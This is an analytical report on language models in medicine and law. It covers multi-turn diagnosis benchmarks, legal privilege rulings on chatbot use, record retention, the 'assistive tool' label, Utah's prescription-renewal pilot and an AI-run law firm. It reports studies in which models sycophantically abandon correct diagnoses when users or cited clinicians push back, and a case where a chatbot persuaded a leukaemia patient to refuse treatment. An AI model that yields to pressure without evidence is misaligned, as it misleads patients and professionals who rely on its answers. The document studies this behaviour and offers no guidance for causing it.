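In medicine, the stronger models recover well from early mistakes if they eventually see all the evidence. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 written cases into pieces and told 11 models to answer only when they had enough information. The models still gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. On one set of exam cases, 76.5% of GPT-5-mini's first answers were right, compared with 94.8% of its final answers, which was almost the same as when it saw the whole case at once. Some weaker models never caught up. A clinician can avoid much of this problem by giving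 the model the full history before asking for a diagnosis.

In a real interview, the model has to ask for the evidence. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when models worked through conversation than when they had a complete record. The models collected only 10% to 37% of the structured information in each case, and most usually stopped before using all 20 turns. A reviewer needs the transcript, rather than a summary, to see which questions the model never asked.

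In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five language models on real questions that patients had asked doctors on Reddit. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on its first answers to 59.0 by the third turn. To test whether earlier mistakes caused the decline, the researchers replaced the models' previous answers with the doctors' own. Scores did not recover for most models, and for three of the five they fell further. Follow-up questions therefore seem to be harder in themselves, and correcting the earlier answers would not fix that.

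### When the model gives way

A model's answer can also change because the user wants a different one, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without mentioning new symptoms, and the models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations.

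Newer models did better. When the patient suggested a wrong but plausible diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna's leading diagnosis changed in 41.5% of those conversations, usually to one that neither the model nor the patient had started with. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one.

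Professionals can have the same effect. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models all the evidence, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong one as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower with the clinicians than with the neighbours. Some of that gap came from differences in wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini still scored 64.9% with the clinicians and 71.8% with the neighbours. It is reasonable to give a clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, but the models often gave up a correct diagnosis without any new evidence against it.

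Other tests had similar results, though the size of the effect varied a lot. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models agreed with false medical claims in only 7% of conversations where the user raised the claim after the model had answered, but that was nearly three times the rate when the claim came with the first question. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models that had first declined to answer later accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

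The final answer alone doesn't show whether the model changed its diagnosis because of a new test result or because the user kept questioning it. A reviewer with the transcript can find where the diagnosis changed and read the message just before it. The change may be sound if that message contains a laboratory result, but the earlier diagnosis is worth reconsidering if the message contains only "are you sure?"

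### A correction that the summary loses

In a variation on the invented case of the urinary infection, the model interviews the patient and a doctor reviews the case later. In her first message, the patient says that she takes aspirin for an irregular heartbeat. In her third, she corrects herself and says that her cardiologist replaced the aspirin with warfarin in the spring. The conversation then moves on to fever, allergies and back pain. The model's summary lists aspirin instead of warfarin.

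The doctor sees only the summary. She looks up aspirin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, finds no warning like the one for warfarin, and approves the prescription. A week later the patient is in hospital with a serious bleed. The doctor had checked for an interaction, but with the wrong drug, and nothing in the summary suggested that the patient had mentioned another one.

A better summary would link each medicine to the message it came from and list corrections separately, for example "aspirin (message 1), replaced by warfarin (message 3)", so the doctor could confirm them in seconds. The clinic could also ask the patient to correct the summary, as Google's system does, although a tired patient may not read a long one closely. Patients also make mistakes when correcting themselves, so the summary should keep both versions and the clinic should compare them with the pharmacy's record.

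The same thing can happen to the client who fell on the steps. He might tell the model that a private landlord owns the building, then mention that his rent goes to a city agency. If the summary mentions only the private landlord, the lawyer has no reason to think of the 90-day notice.

### Who should monitor the conversations?

The professional who relies on a conversation should read the parts that bear on the decision, and the whole transcript if the risk is high. The clinic or law firm should find out how often the system goes wrong across all conversations. To do this, the organization can read every transcript, read a sample, set alerts for certain topics, or have a second model review the transcripts.

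Reading everything is the most thorough method, but in a busy clinic it would take so long that staff would probably start to skim.

Sampling takes much less work than reading every conversation but protects few individual patients. If a clinic's model handles 200 conversations a day and 2 of them contain a serious error, a reader who picks 10 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones that day, and about a 95% chance over 30 days. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system keeps losing corrections, but usually too late for the first patients affected.

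Alerts work immediately, but only for dangers that somebody thought of in advance, such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts, blood thinners or court deadlines. An alert for warfarin would have caught the lost correction if the software had searched the transcript instead of the summary. The alert would also need to recognise misspellings and brand names such as "Coumadin".

A second model can read every transcript cheaply. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models to judge medical output. Studies that compared the models' judgments with those of human experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied substantially between tasks. Models used as judges can favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and output from related models. They may also overlook the same things as the model they check. Hiding which model wrote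 the output, repeating the judgment and combining several judges can all help.

Models can get even simple judgments wrong. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini decided which listed disease matched a model's written diagnosis. Fang and colleagues had two resident doctors check 70 of these decisions. The doctors chose the same option as GPT-5-mini in 80.7% of their ratings, but confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had counted as correct. Judging whether a treatment plan is safe, as a clinic might want a second model to do, is considerably harder.

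False alarms are another difficulty, because serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 conversations contain a serious error, and the second model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 8 conversations with serious errors and about 50 without. Staff then have about 58 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but they never see the other two that contain serious errors.

A sensible clinic would combine these methods. It would set alerts for known dangers and have a second model compare the medicines in every summary with those in the transcript, a narrow task whose results a person can easily check. Staff would read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. These readers must already owe the patient or client a duty of confidentiality. If the developer's employees also read conversations, the contract should specify when they may do so and what they may see.

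### The Heppner ruling

A court may also order someone to hand over a conversation. In the United States, two doctrines can prevent this. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that one side prepares for a lawsuit, and protects the lawyer's own thinking most strongly. Neither protects the underlying facts. An opponent can't make the client reveal what he told his lawyer about looking at his phone when he fell, but can ask him under oath whether he was looking at it.

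In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) applied both doctrines to a consumer chatbot. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. His lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

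Rakoff refused attorney-client privilege on three grounds:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer. Rakoff thought this was enough to decide the point.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and replies, train its models on them, and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
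3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice in the sense that the privilege requires. Rakoff found this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But no lawyer had directed him to, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later shared them with his lawyers. He had also typed information from his lawyers into Claude. Rakoff held that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

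The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and because the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them. The lawyers said the documents later affected their strategy. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier New York decision that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

### Rulings that went the other way

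Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. The same day as the announcement, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). The defendants wanted everything about the self-represented plaintiff's use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti held that they had asked too late, that the material was irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing, and that the work-product doctrine protected it anyway. A party loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti reasoned that using ChatGPT did neither, since AI programs "are tools, not persons".

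McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, and describes Rakoff's work-product ruling as surprising.

In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment discrimination case in which the plaintiff again had no lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* because the federal rule for civil cases protects what a party prepares, not just what a lawyer prepares, and because a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She also doubted that using a company's chatbot gives up all privacy, since nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and the same reasoning would leave Gmail users with no confidentiality.

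The plaintiff still had to name the AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential information. He had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy, and the employer needed it to find out whether its information was safe. Dominguez Braswell also barred him from putting such information into mainstream tools like standard ChatGPT. Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) explains that the order permits AI use if certain confidentiality measures are in place.

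| | *Heppner* | *Warner* | *Morgan* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil | Civil |
| Did the user have a lawyer? | Yes, but the lawyer did not direct the use | No | No |
| Attorney-client privilege | Refused | Not decided | Not decided |
| Work-product protection | Refused | Granted | Granted, but not for the tool's name |
| Effect of using a company's chatbot | The exchanges were not confidential | No loss of work-product protection | No automatic loss of work-product protection |

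In late April, Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) listed only these three rulings, none of which binds other courts. They conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the facts differ, but together they mean that someone without a lawyer may get more protection for a chat than someone with one. It is unclear whether the chat would be protected if a person who has a lawyer in a civil case consulted a chatbot on their own. The text of the civil rule favours protection, but Rakoff might well refuse it, since the New York decision he rejected was a civil case.

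### What changes when a lawyer directs the use

Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, the model "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent. The comparison comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover a client's conversations with an accountant who worked for the law firm. If the lawyers had directed Heppner, the objection that they had not asked for the documents would also no longer apply.

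A lawyer's direction would not make a consumer chatbot confidential, though. A lawyer who tells a client to use a service whose terms allow training and disclosure has dealt with Rakoff's third ground but perhaps not his second. Law firms therefore recommend combining direction with a better contract. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* advises lawyers to initiate and document the use themselves, prefer business versions with confidentiality agreements, and find out whether a vendor keeps what users enter. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) similarly distinguishes consumer tools from business tools.

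This advice is prudent, but courts have not confirmed that it works. Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?* (2026), a commentary by two former prosecutors, notes that *Heppner* did not decide what happens if a lawyer writes the prompts or the client uses a secure business platform. It adds that a vendor that doesn't train on the data will still answer subpoenas.

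A lawyer's own prompts probably have the strongest claim to protection from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California held that the prompts lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT before suing OpenAI were work product, except for those that produced results the lawyers used in their complaint. When a client uses a model, a written instruction from the lawyer naming the tool, the task and the information to enter would be much better evidence that the lawyer directed the client's use of it than a line in the engagement letter permitting AI in general.

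### What must be kept, and for how long?

Most record-keeping rules are older than language models and don't mention conversations with them.

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records, US hospitals in Medicare | The hospital | Five years; state law may require longer |
| Medical records, New York doctors | The doctor | Six years, and longer for children |
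| Adult hospital records, NHS England | The hospital | Generally eight years after the last treatment |
| Records of clients' money, ABA Model Rules | The law firm | Five years after the work ends; seven in New York |
| Logs of high-risk systems, EU AI Act | The developer and the deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Evidence relevant to an expected lawsuit | Anyone who expects to be a party | Until the duty to preserve it ends |

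The Model Rules set no general period for keeping the rest of a client's file. Many firms choose a period longer than the time limit for a malpractice claim.

Whether a conversation belongs in the medical record depends largely on how the clinician used it. US privacy rules give patients a right to see the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. If a model interviewed the patient and the doctor relied on the transcript, the patient probably has a right to see it. That right probably doesn't extend to a general question a clinician asked about two drugs without naming a patient.

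Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires developers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties do not apply yet. They also don't clearly require anyone to keep the words of a conversation. A log might show that the doctor approved a draft at 10:42 but not that the patient had corrected her list of medicines in the third message.

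A litigation hold overrides any deletion schedule. Once a clinic or firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant material, including by switching off automatic deletion in its AI tools. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

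A hold can also cover conversations that users thought they had deleted. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased. The order lasted until September. OpenAI later had to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

### The case against keeping everything

Keeping every conversation forever is risky because patients tell chatbots things that have nothing to do with their treatment. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Old transcripts can also be stolen, and a thief would get far less from a clinic that deletes unneeded conversations after six months than from one that has kept ten years of them.

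Keeping conversations also creates a risk in court. A careful lawyer may ask a model for the best arguments against a client, and a careful doctor may ask whether a patient's headache could be a bleed that the doctor missed. These are good questions, but they can look damaging to a jury. Some professionals will stop asking them if they know that every prompt will be kept for years.

Deleting everything would be worse, because the people who most need the record often don't control it. In the case of the lost correction, the patient's third message may be the only proof that she told the clinic about the warfarin. The transcript can also protect professionals, for example by showing that the patient denied taking a blood thinner.

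The best test for keeping a conversation is probably whether it replaced a record the professional would have kept anyway. When a model interviews a client or patient, the transcript replaces the professional's own notes, so it should stay in the file as long as everything else there. When a clinician asks a model about a drug interaction, a brief note in the patient's record is usually enough. The clinic can then delete the conversation on a fixed schedule, unless a legal hold or another rule of law requires the clinic to keep it longer.

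### Chats that clients and patients bring

Much of this is beyond the professional's control when people consult a chatbot alone. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot persuaded him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make his condition worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited and misdescribed. Both contradicted the chatbot, but Riley still refused treatment. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

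Only the developer can monitor such a conversation as it happens. It can look for general dangers, such as talk of suicide or of stopping a medicine, but it doesn't have the patient's chart and can't know what the oncologist said. Doctors and lawyers shouldn't have access to people's private chats, and few people would want them to. Their responsibility begins when a patient or client mentions a chat, or when they have reason to suspect that one is influencing a decision.

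So many people now use chatbots that it makes sense for doctors to ask every patient about them. A doctor can ask what the patient told the chatbot, what it answered, and whether the patient has started or stopped anything as a result. The doctor can also ask whether the answer changed after the patient objected, because a diagnosis that appeared only on the third attempt may be the patient's own idea.

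The doctor doesn't have to read the patient's whole conversation with the chatbot. The patient can point to the part that worries them, and the doctor can check the facts behind it. The doctor should record any new symptom or medicine as reported by the patient. If the doctor sees that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, such as to stop taking warfarin, they need to correct it and record the correction.

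Lawyers need to raise clients' use of AI at the first meeting. The two former prosecutors in Bloomberg Government say lawyers must tell clients not to do their own AI research, though they admit some clients will find this controlling or suspect a financial motive. A flat ban may also lead clients to hide their AI use. Explaining the *Heppner* ruling and offering a tool the firm controls seems more likely to work.

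The client should also know not to paste the lawyer's emails into a consumer chatbot. One participant in JUSTICE's British survey did this, and under Rakoff's reasoning doing so could give up the privilege in the emails. The client also shouldn't delete old chats about the dispute, since that could amount to destroying evidence. The lawyer should read the relevant chats, even though that won't make them privileged. The New York client, for instance, may have told a chatbot about his rent going to a city agency and never thought to tell his lawyer.

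## Is "assistive tool" an accurate description of these systems?

Developers, regulators and doctors' organisations mostly describe language models as assistive tools, meaning aids to a professional who makes the decision. The description fits the clinician in the invented case, who asked about two drugs and could have ignored the answer. It fits other uses less well, such as a patient asking a chatbot about warfarin with no professional present, even when the underlying model is the same.

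### What the description does

Calling a model an assistive tool protects the professional's authority. In June 2026, the AMA adopted the principle that AI assists and does not decide on its own. This gives doctors grounds to object when a hospital or insurer wants to treat the software's answer as final. The same AMA policies oppose replacing a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems in insurers' coverage decisions.

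The description also affects regulation. Under the FDA's test, software can be exempt from the rules for medical devices only if it supports a clinician's judgment rather than replacing it. A developer who wants to avoid those rules therefore has a strong reason to present a product as support for clinicians.

Finally, it gives legal weight to disclaimers. The licence in the Alabama heart-screening case, which left final decisions to the clinic, helped the software company defeat the negligence allegations. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and contracts, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a chatbot that answers questions about one person's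 case.

A product can have all of these benefits even if the professional it supposedly assists never looks at the output.

### A role that somebody has to perform

The best argument for calling these systems assistive tools is that it makes one person clearly accountable. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. When they treated a model as a tool, they knew who made the decision and who would have to justify it. When they treated it as a teammate, they were less sure who owned the outcome, and some delayed or abandoned projects for that reason. They still found the teammate role useful for brainstorming, as long as a person kept the final judgment.

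Calling a model an assistive tool also encourages caution. A lawyer who thinks of it as a colleague may trust its research as they would a colleague's, and is less likely to remember that it has no duty to be right.

Besides calling the model a tool, the people in these interviews narrowed its task, added review steps and made sure that a person visibly had the final say. If they couldn't make the roles clear, they often dropped the project. One engineer credited the breakthrough to a clearer role rather than a better model. The interviews were not about law or medicine, but there too a model probably becomes a tool because of how people organise the work around it, and a vendor can use the word without organising any of that work.

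The main argument against the term "assistive tool" is that it can imply a human review that nobody performs, as when a local lawyer files a brief without opening the cases it cites. The lawyer is then responsible for a decision they didn't really make, and the developer can design the product for a careful reviewer who isn't there.

Planting errors in a system's output can show whether human reviewers catch its mistakes. If a clinic's doctors approve nearly all of the planted errors, the system is making the decisions, even if the contract describes it as an assistive tool.

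### When the public use a model alone

The best test of what happens without a professional is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, for comparison, whatever source they would normally use.

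Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

Users and models both contributed to this gap of about 60 points in naming the condition. Users often left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside wrong ones, and users failed to pick it out. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

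The participants were acting out scenarios, and people may describe their own symptoms better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that the problem had gone away, because the 2024 models already scored about 95% on their own. The researchers also tried simulated patients in place of people, but the results didn't predict how real users would do. Developers need to test their products with members of the public.

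In one sense, the Oxford trial supports the word "tool", because the results depended heavily on the user's skill. A clinician can tell which symptoms matter and recognise the right diagnosis in a list of four, but the patient usually can't do either. "Assistive" is inaccurate because it suggests that someone with those skills is present.

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts what a model should tell someone who is on their own. In seven workshops held in August 2023, the experts picked a few questions from a set of 33 realistic ones, many of them taken from a legal advice forum on Reddit. They then considered seven kinds of reply, from a refusal to a recommendation of what to do. Most preferred something in between, such as giving relevant information or helping the user work through the question. Few wanted the model to recommend an action,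 and nobody chose a content warning.

The experts distinguished legal information from legal opinion. For example, a statement that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State is information. Saying that a particular person who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could be guilty of it is an opinion, because this applies the law to that person's facts. The experts also counted predicting who will win, recommending a step, and weighing an action's risks against its benefits as opinion.

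Many of the experts liked the idea of a model that asks follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. They worried that users' accounts left out so much, and thought a model could help people work out what to ask and which facts matter. But one objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them requires deep judgment: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

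The invented New York case shows why the distinction is hard to apply. The statement that people have three years to sue for personal injury is only information, but this client would lose his claim if he relied on it. Asking who owns the building could save the claim, but that question begins to apply the law to his facts. A rule that confined chatbots to information could therefore allow the harmful statement and discourage the useful question. A better rule would let the chatbot ask about ownership, explain that a claim against the city can require a formal notice within 90 days, and tell him to see a lawyer this week.

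These views came from 20 people, most of them in the United States, when GPT-4 was the leading model. OpenAI helped fund the research. Cheong and colleagues found that experts who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal answers. Lawyers use AI far more now, so repeating the workshops might well produce more permissive advice.

### What developers forbid and what they advertise

Developers' written terms are stricter than these experts were. The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that this was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

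The policy therefore restricts how customers may use the model more than what the model will answer. A company that sold ChatGPT's answers as legal advice without involving a lawyer would be breaking it. A man at home who asks ChatGPT how long he has to sue may also be breaking it, but ChatGPT will still answer him.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps so that its answers draw on their data. The company said the product was intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. It also said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. These statements don't strictly contradict the policy, since explaining a blood test is different from treating a disease. But the main reason to connect a medical record is to get an answer tailored to the patient, and no licensed professional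 has to be involved.

Anthropic's position has a similar gap. Its usage policy requires businesses that offer legal or medical advice to consumers through its model, Claude, to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the output first. In the same month that ChatGPT Health appeared, Anthropic began letting some subscribers connect their health records to Claude, which can then explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. No professional reviews those answers. A small company building a health app on Claude may have to pay for a professional review that Anthropic does not provide for Claude's own users.

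It would be a loss if both companies stopped their models from helping patients. Many people can't get a prompt explanation of their test results from a doctor, and a patient who arrives with good questions may get more out of the appointment. The terms would be more accurate, though, if the companies acknowledged in them that people will use the products for personal advice with no professional involved.

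Warnings inside the conversation have almost disappeared. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022 and just under 1% did in 2025. The decline may matter less than it seems, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. But a developer can't easily rely on users understanding a product's limits if only the terms of service mention them.

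Some sellers of legal products have made much bolder claims. DoNotPay, a US company, advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025, the agency finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The agency had to decide only whether the advertising was true, not whether software can practise law.

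### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system in Utah does more than give advice, because it can renew prescriptions. TechTarget reports that it can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

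Before the launch, Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its system with human clinicians in 500 urgent care cases. The company reported that the treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Renewing a prescription is a different task from treating a new problem in urgent care, because the doctor has to decide whether a patient who has taken the same tablets for three years should keep taking them.

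In the trial itself, the system passed 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending renewal, and the reviewing doctors disagreed with about one in eleven of the recommendations it made. The sample was small, but the doctors disagreed too often for their signatures to be treated as a formality.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users substantially less likely, and cited hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

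The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wants the program suspended and complained that nobody had consulted it. Its main medical concern was that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This harm wouldn't show up as a safety incident, because each renewal could look correct on its own even though the patient would be better off on another drug.

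Utah's AI office responded by pointing to the doctors' review, but the purpose of the trial is to move beyond it.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require access to the patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may approve a renewal after a quick look at a list of medicines. But if something seems odd, that doctor can open the full record or phone the patient, and an automated system without access to the record can do neither.

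"Assistive tool" is at best a partial description of the opening phase, when a doctor can refuse each renewal but the system does the rest of the work. Once renewals are automatic, the description will be wrong for most of them.

It is harder to say who will then be responsible. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic. The company has malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would probably have somebody to collect from, but only after the harm is done. The licensing board could suspend a doctor who renewed prescriptions carelessly, but if the software does so, the state has to rely on its agreement with the company. According to Fierce Healthcare, such arrangements last only one to three years.

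### A law firm that runs on AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, dealt with responsibility differently when it authorised Garfield AI as a law firm in May 2025. Garfield was the first law firm there to provide its services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, the usual limit for small claims. Its software drafts reminders, which start at £2 each, then formal demands and the papers for a court claim.

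The SRA authorised the firm rather than the model. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance. The SRA also said that the system would not propose case law, because of the high risk of hallucination, and would take no step without the client's approval. Philip Young, a former litigator who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and later check only a sample.

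These safeguards protect against different things. A café owner who approves a claim form can confirm the amount of the unpaid invoice, but probably doesn't know that the time limit for most contract debts is six years, or whether a customer's complaint about the food is a good defence. The client's approval prevents the system from starting an unwanted lawsuit, but only the firm can make sure the claim is legally sound. That check will weaken when the solicitor reads only a sample.

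This arrangement suits debt letters because they follow a pattern, a solicitor can compare them with the invoice, and the sum at stake has a limit. Using it for claims like the New York client's would be much riskier, where the whole case may depend on a fact he didn't think to mention.

Garfield's clients need to know that a solicitor is responsible for the work, which is true, but they don't have to believe that a solicitor made every decision. The comparison below shows how much this varies between arrangements.

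| Arrangement | Who decides in practice | Who answers for a mistake | Is "assistive tool" accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician asks a model about two drugs | The clinician | The clinician and perhaps the hospital or developer | Yes |
| A person asks a chatbot and acts on the answer | That person, often on the strength of the answer | Unclear; the developer's terms put most of the risk on the user | No, because there is no professional to assist |
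| Doctronic, opening phase | The system recommends and a doctor authorises | The doctor and the company | Partly; it depends on how much the doctor can investigate |
| Doctronic, automated phase | The system, for most renewals | Mainly the company and its insurer | No |
| Garfield | The software drafts and the client approves | The firm and its named solicitors | Partly; it assists the client more than the solicitor |

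### Practising without a licence

A system that gives personal advice with no professional involved may be doing work that the law reserves for licensed people. Every US state restricts the practice of law and medicine this way, and violations can be crimes. The usual aim is to protect the public from incompetent advisers, though critics have long complained that the rules for lawyers also make legal help unaffordable.

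Courts have struggled for decades to separate information from advice. In 1966 Connecticut's highest court held that Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, had practised law by publishing a booklet about trusts. The next year New York's highest court allowed him to keep selling a book on how to avoid probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot writes a new answer for each user's facts, which makes it look more like an adviser. But no person at the company reads the question or writes the answer.

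Cheong and colleagues quote Texas guidelines for court staff that show how fine the distinction can be. A clerk may explain how to file a small claim but may not say whether one would be better than an ordinary lawsuit, while ChatGPT will answer both questions.

England has a narrower rule. Anyone there may give legal advice, and Parliament has reserved only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Garfield therefore needed authorisation to bring its clients' claims to court, but a chatbot that only explains the law to the same café owner needs none. People in England can get advice from such a chatbot, but they have no regulator to complain to.

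The insurer's lawsuit over the reopened disability claim could test the American rule against unlicensed practice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026, and says that ChatGPT's help to the claimant led to a stream of filings that the insurer had to pay to answer. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The insurer is an unusual party to make this complaint, since the rule exists mainly to protect the person who gets the advice.

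The court may be able to avoid deciding whether a chatbot's legal advice counts as practising law. If it ruled that OpenAI practises law whenever ChatGPT applies a rule to a user's facts, the company could no longer lawfully provide much of what millions of people use chatbots for. If it ruled that software can never practise law, people who get bad advice would have to rely on negligence, product liability or consumer protection law.

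State governments have mostly used consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

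These are allegations, and only some of them concern medical advice. But the approach avoids the argument about who is practising medicine. The states have to show that the company misrepresented its product. A disclaimer in the terms is a weaker defence against that claim than against a charge of unlicensed practice, because a court can compare the disclaimer with everything else the company told the public.

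Since January 2026, a California law, AB 489, has forbidden AI products to use terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is giving the advice or care. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from giving the kind of answer a doctor would give.

### Can an AI system earn authority without a licence?

The AMA spent much of 2026 defending the distinction between doctors and software. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a framework the AMA released in August with the Digital Medicine Society, under which individual tasks will change but doctors keep responsibility for clinical judgment, human connection and the proper use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that merely performing a diagnostic test is not practicing medicine.

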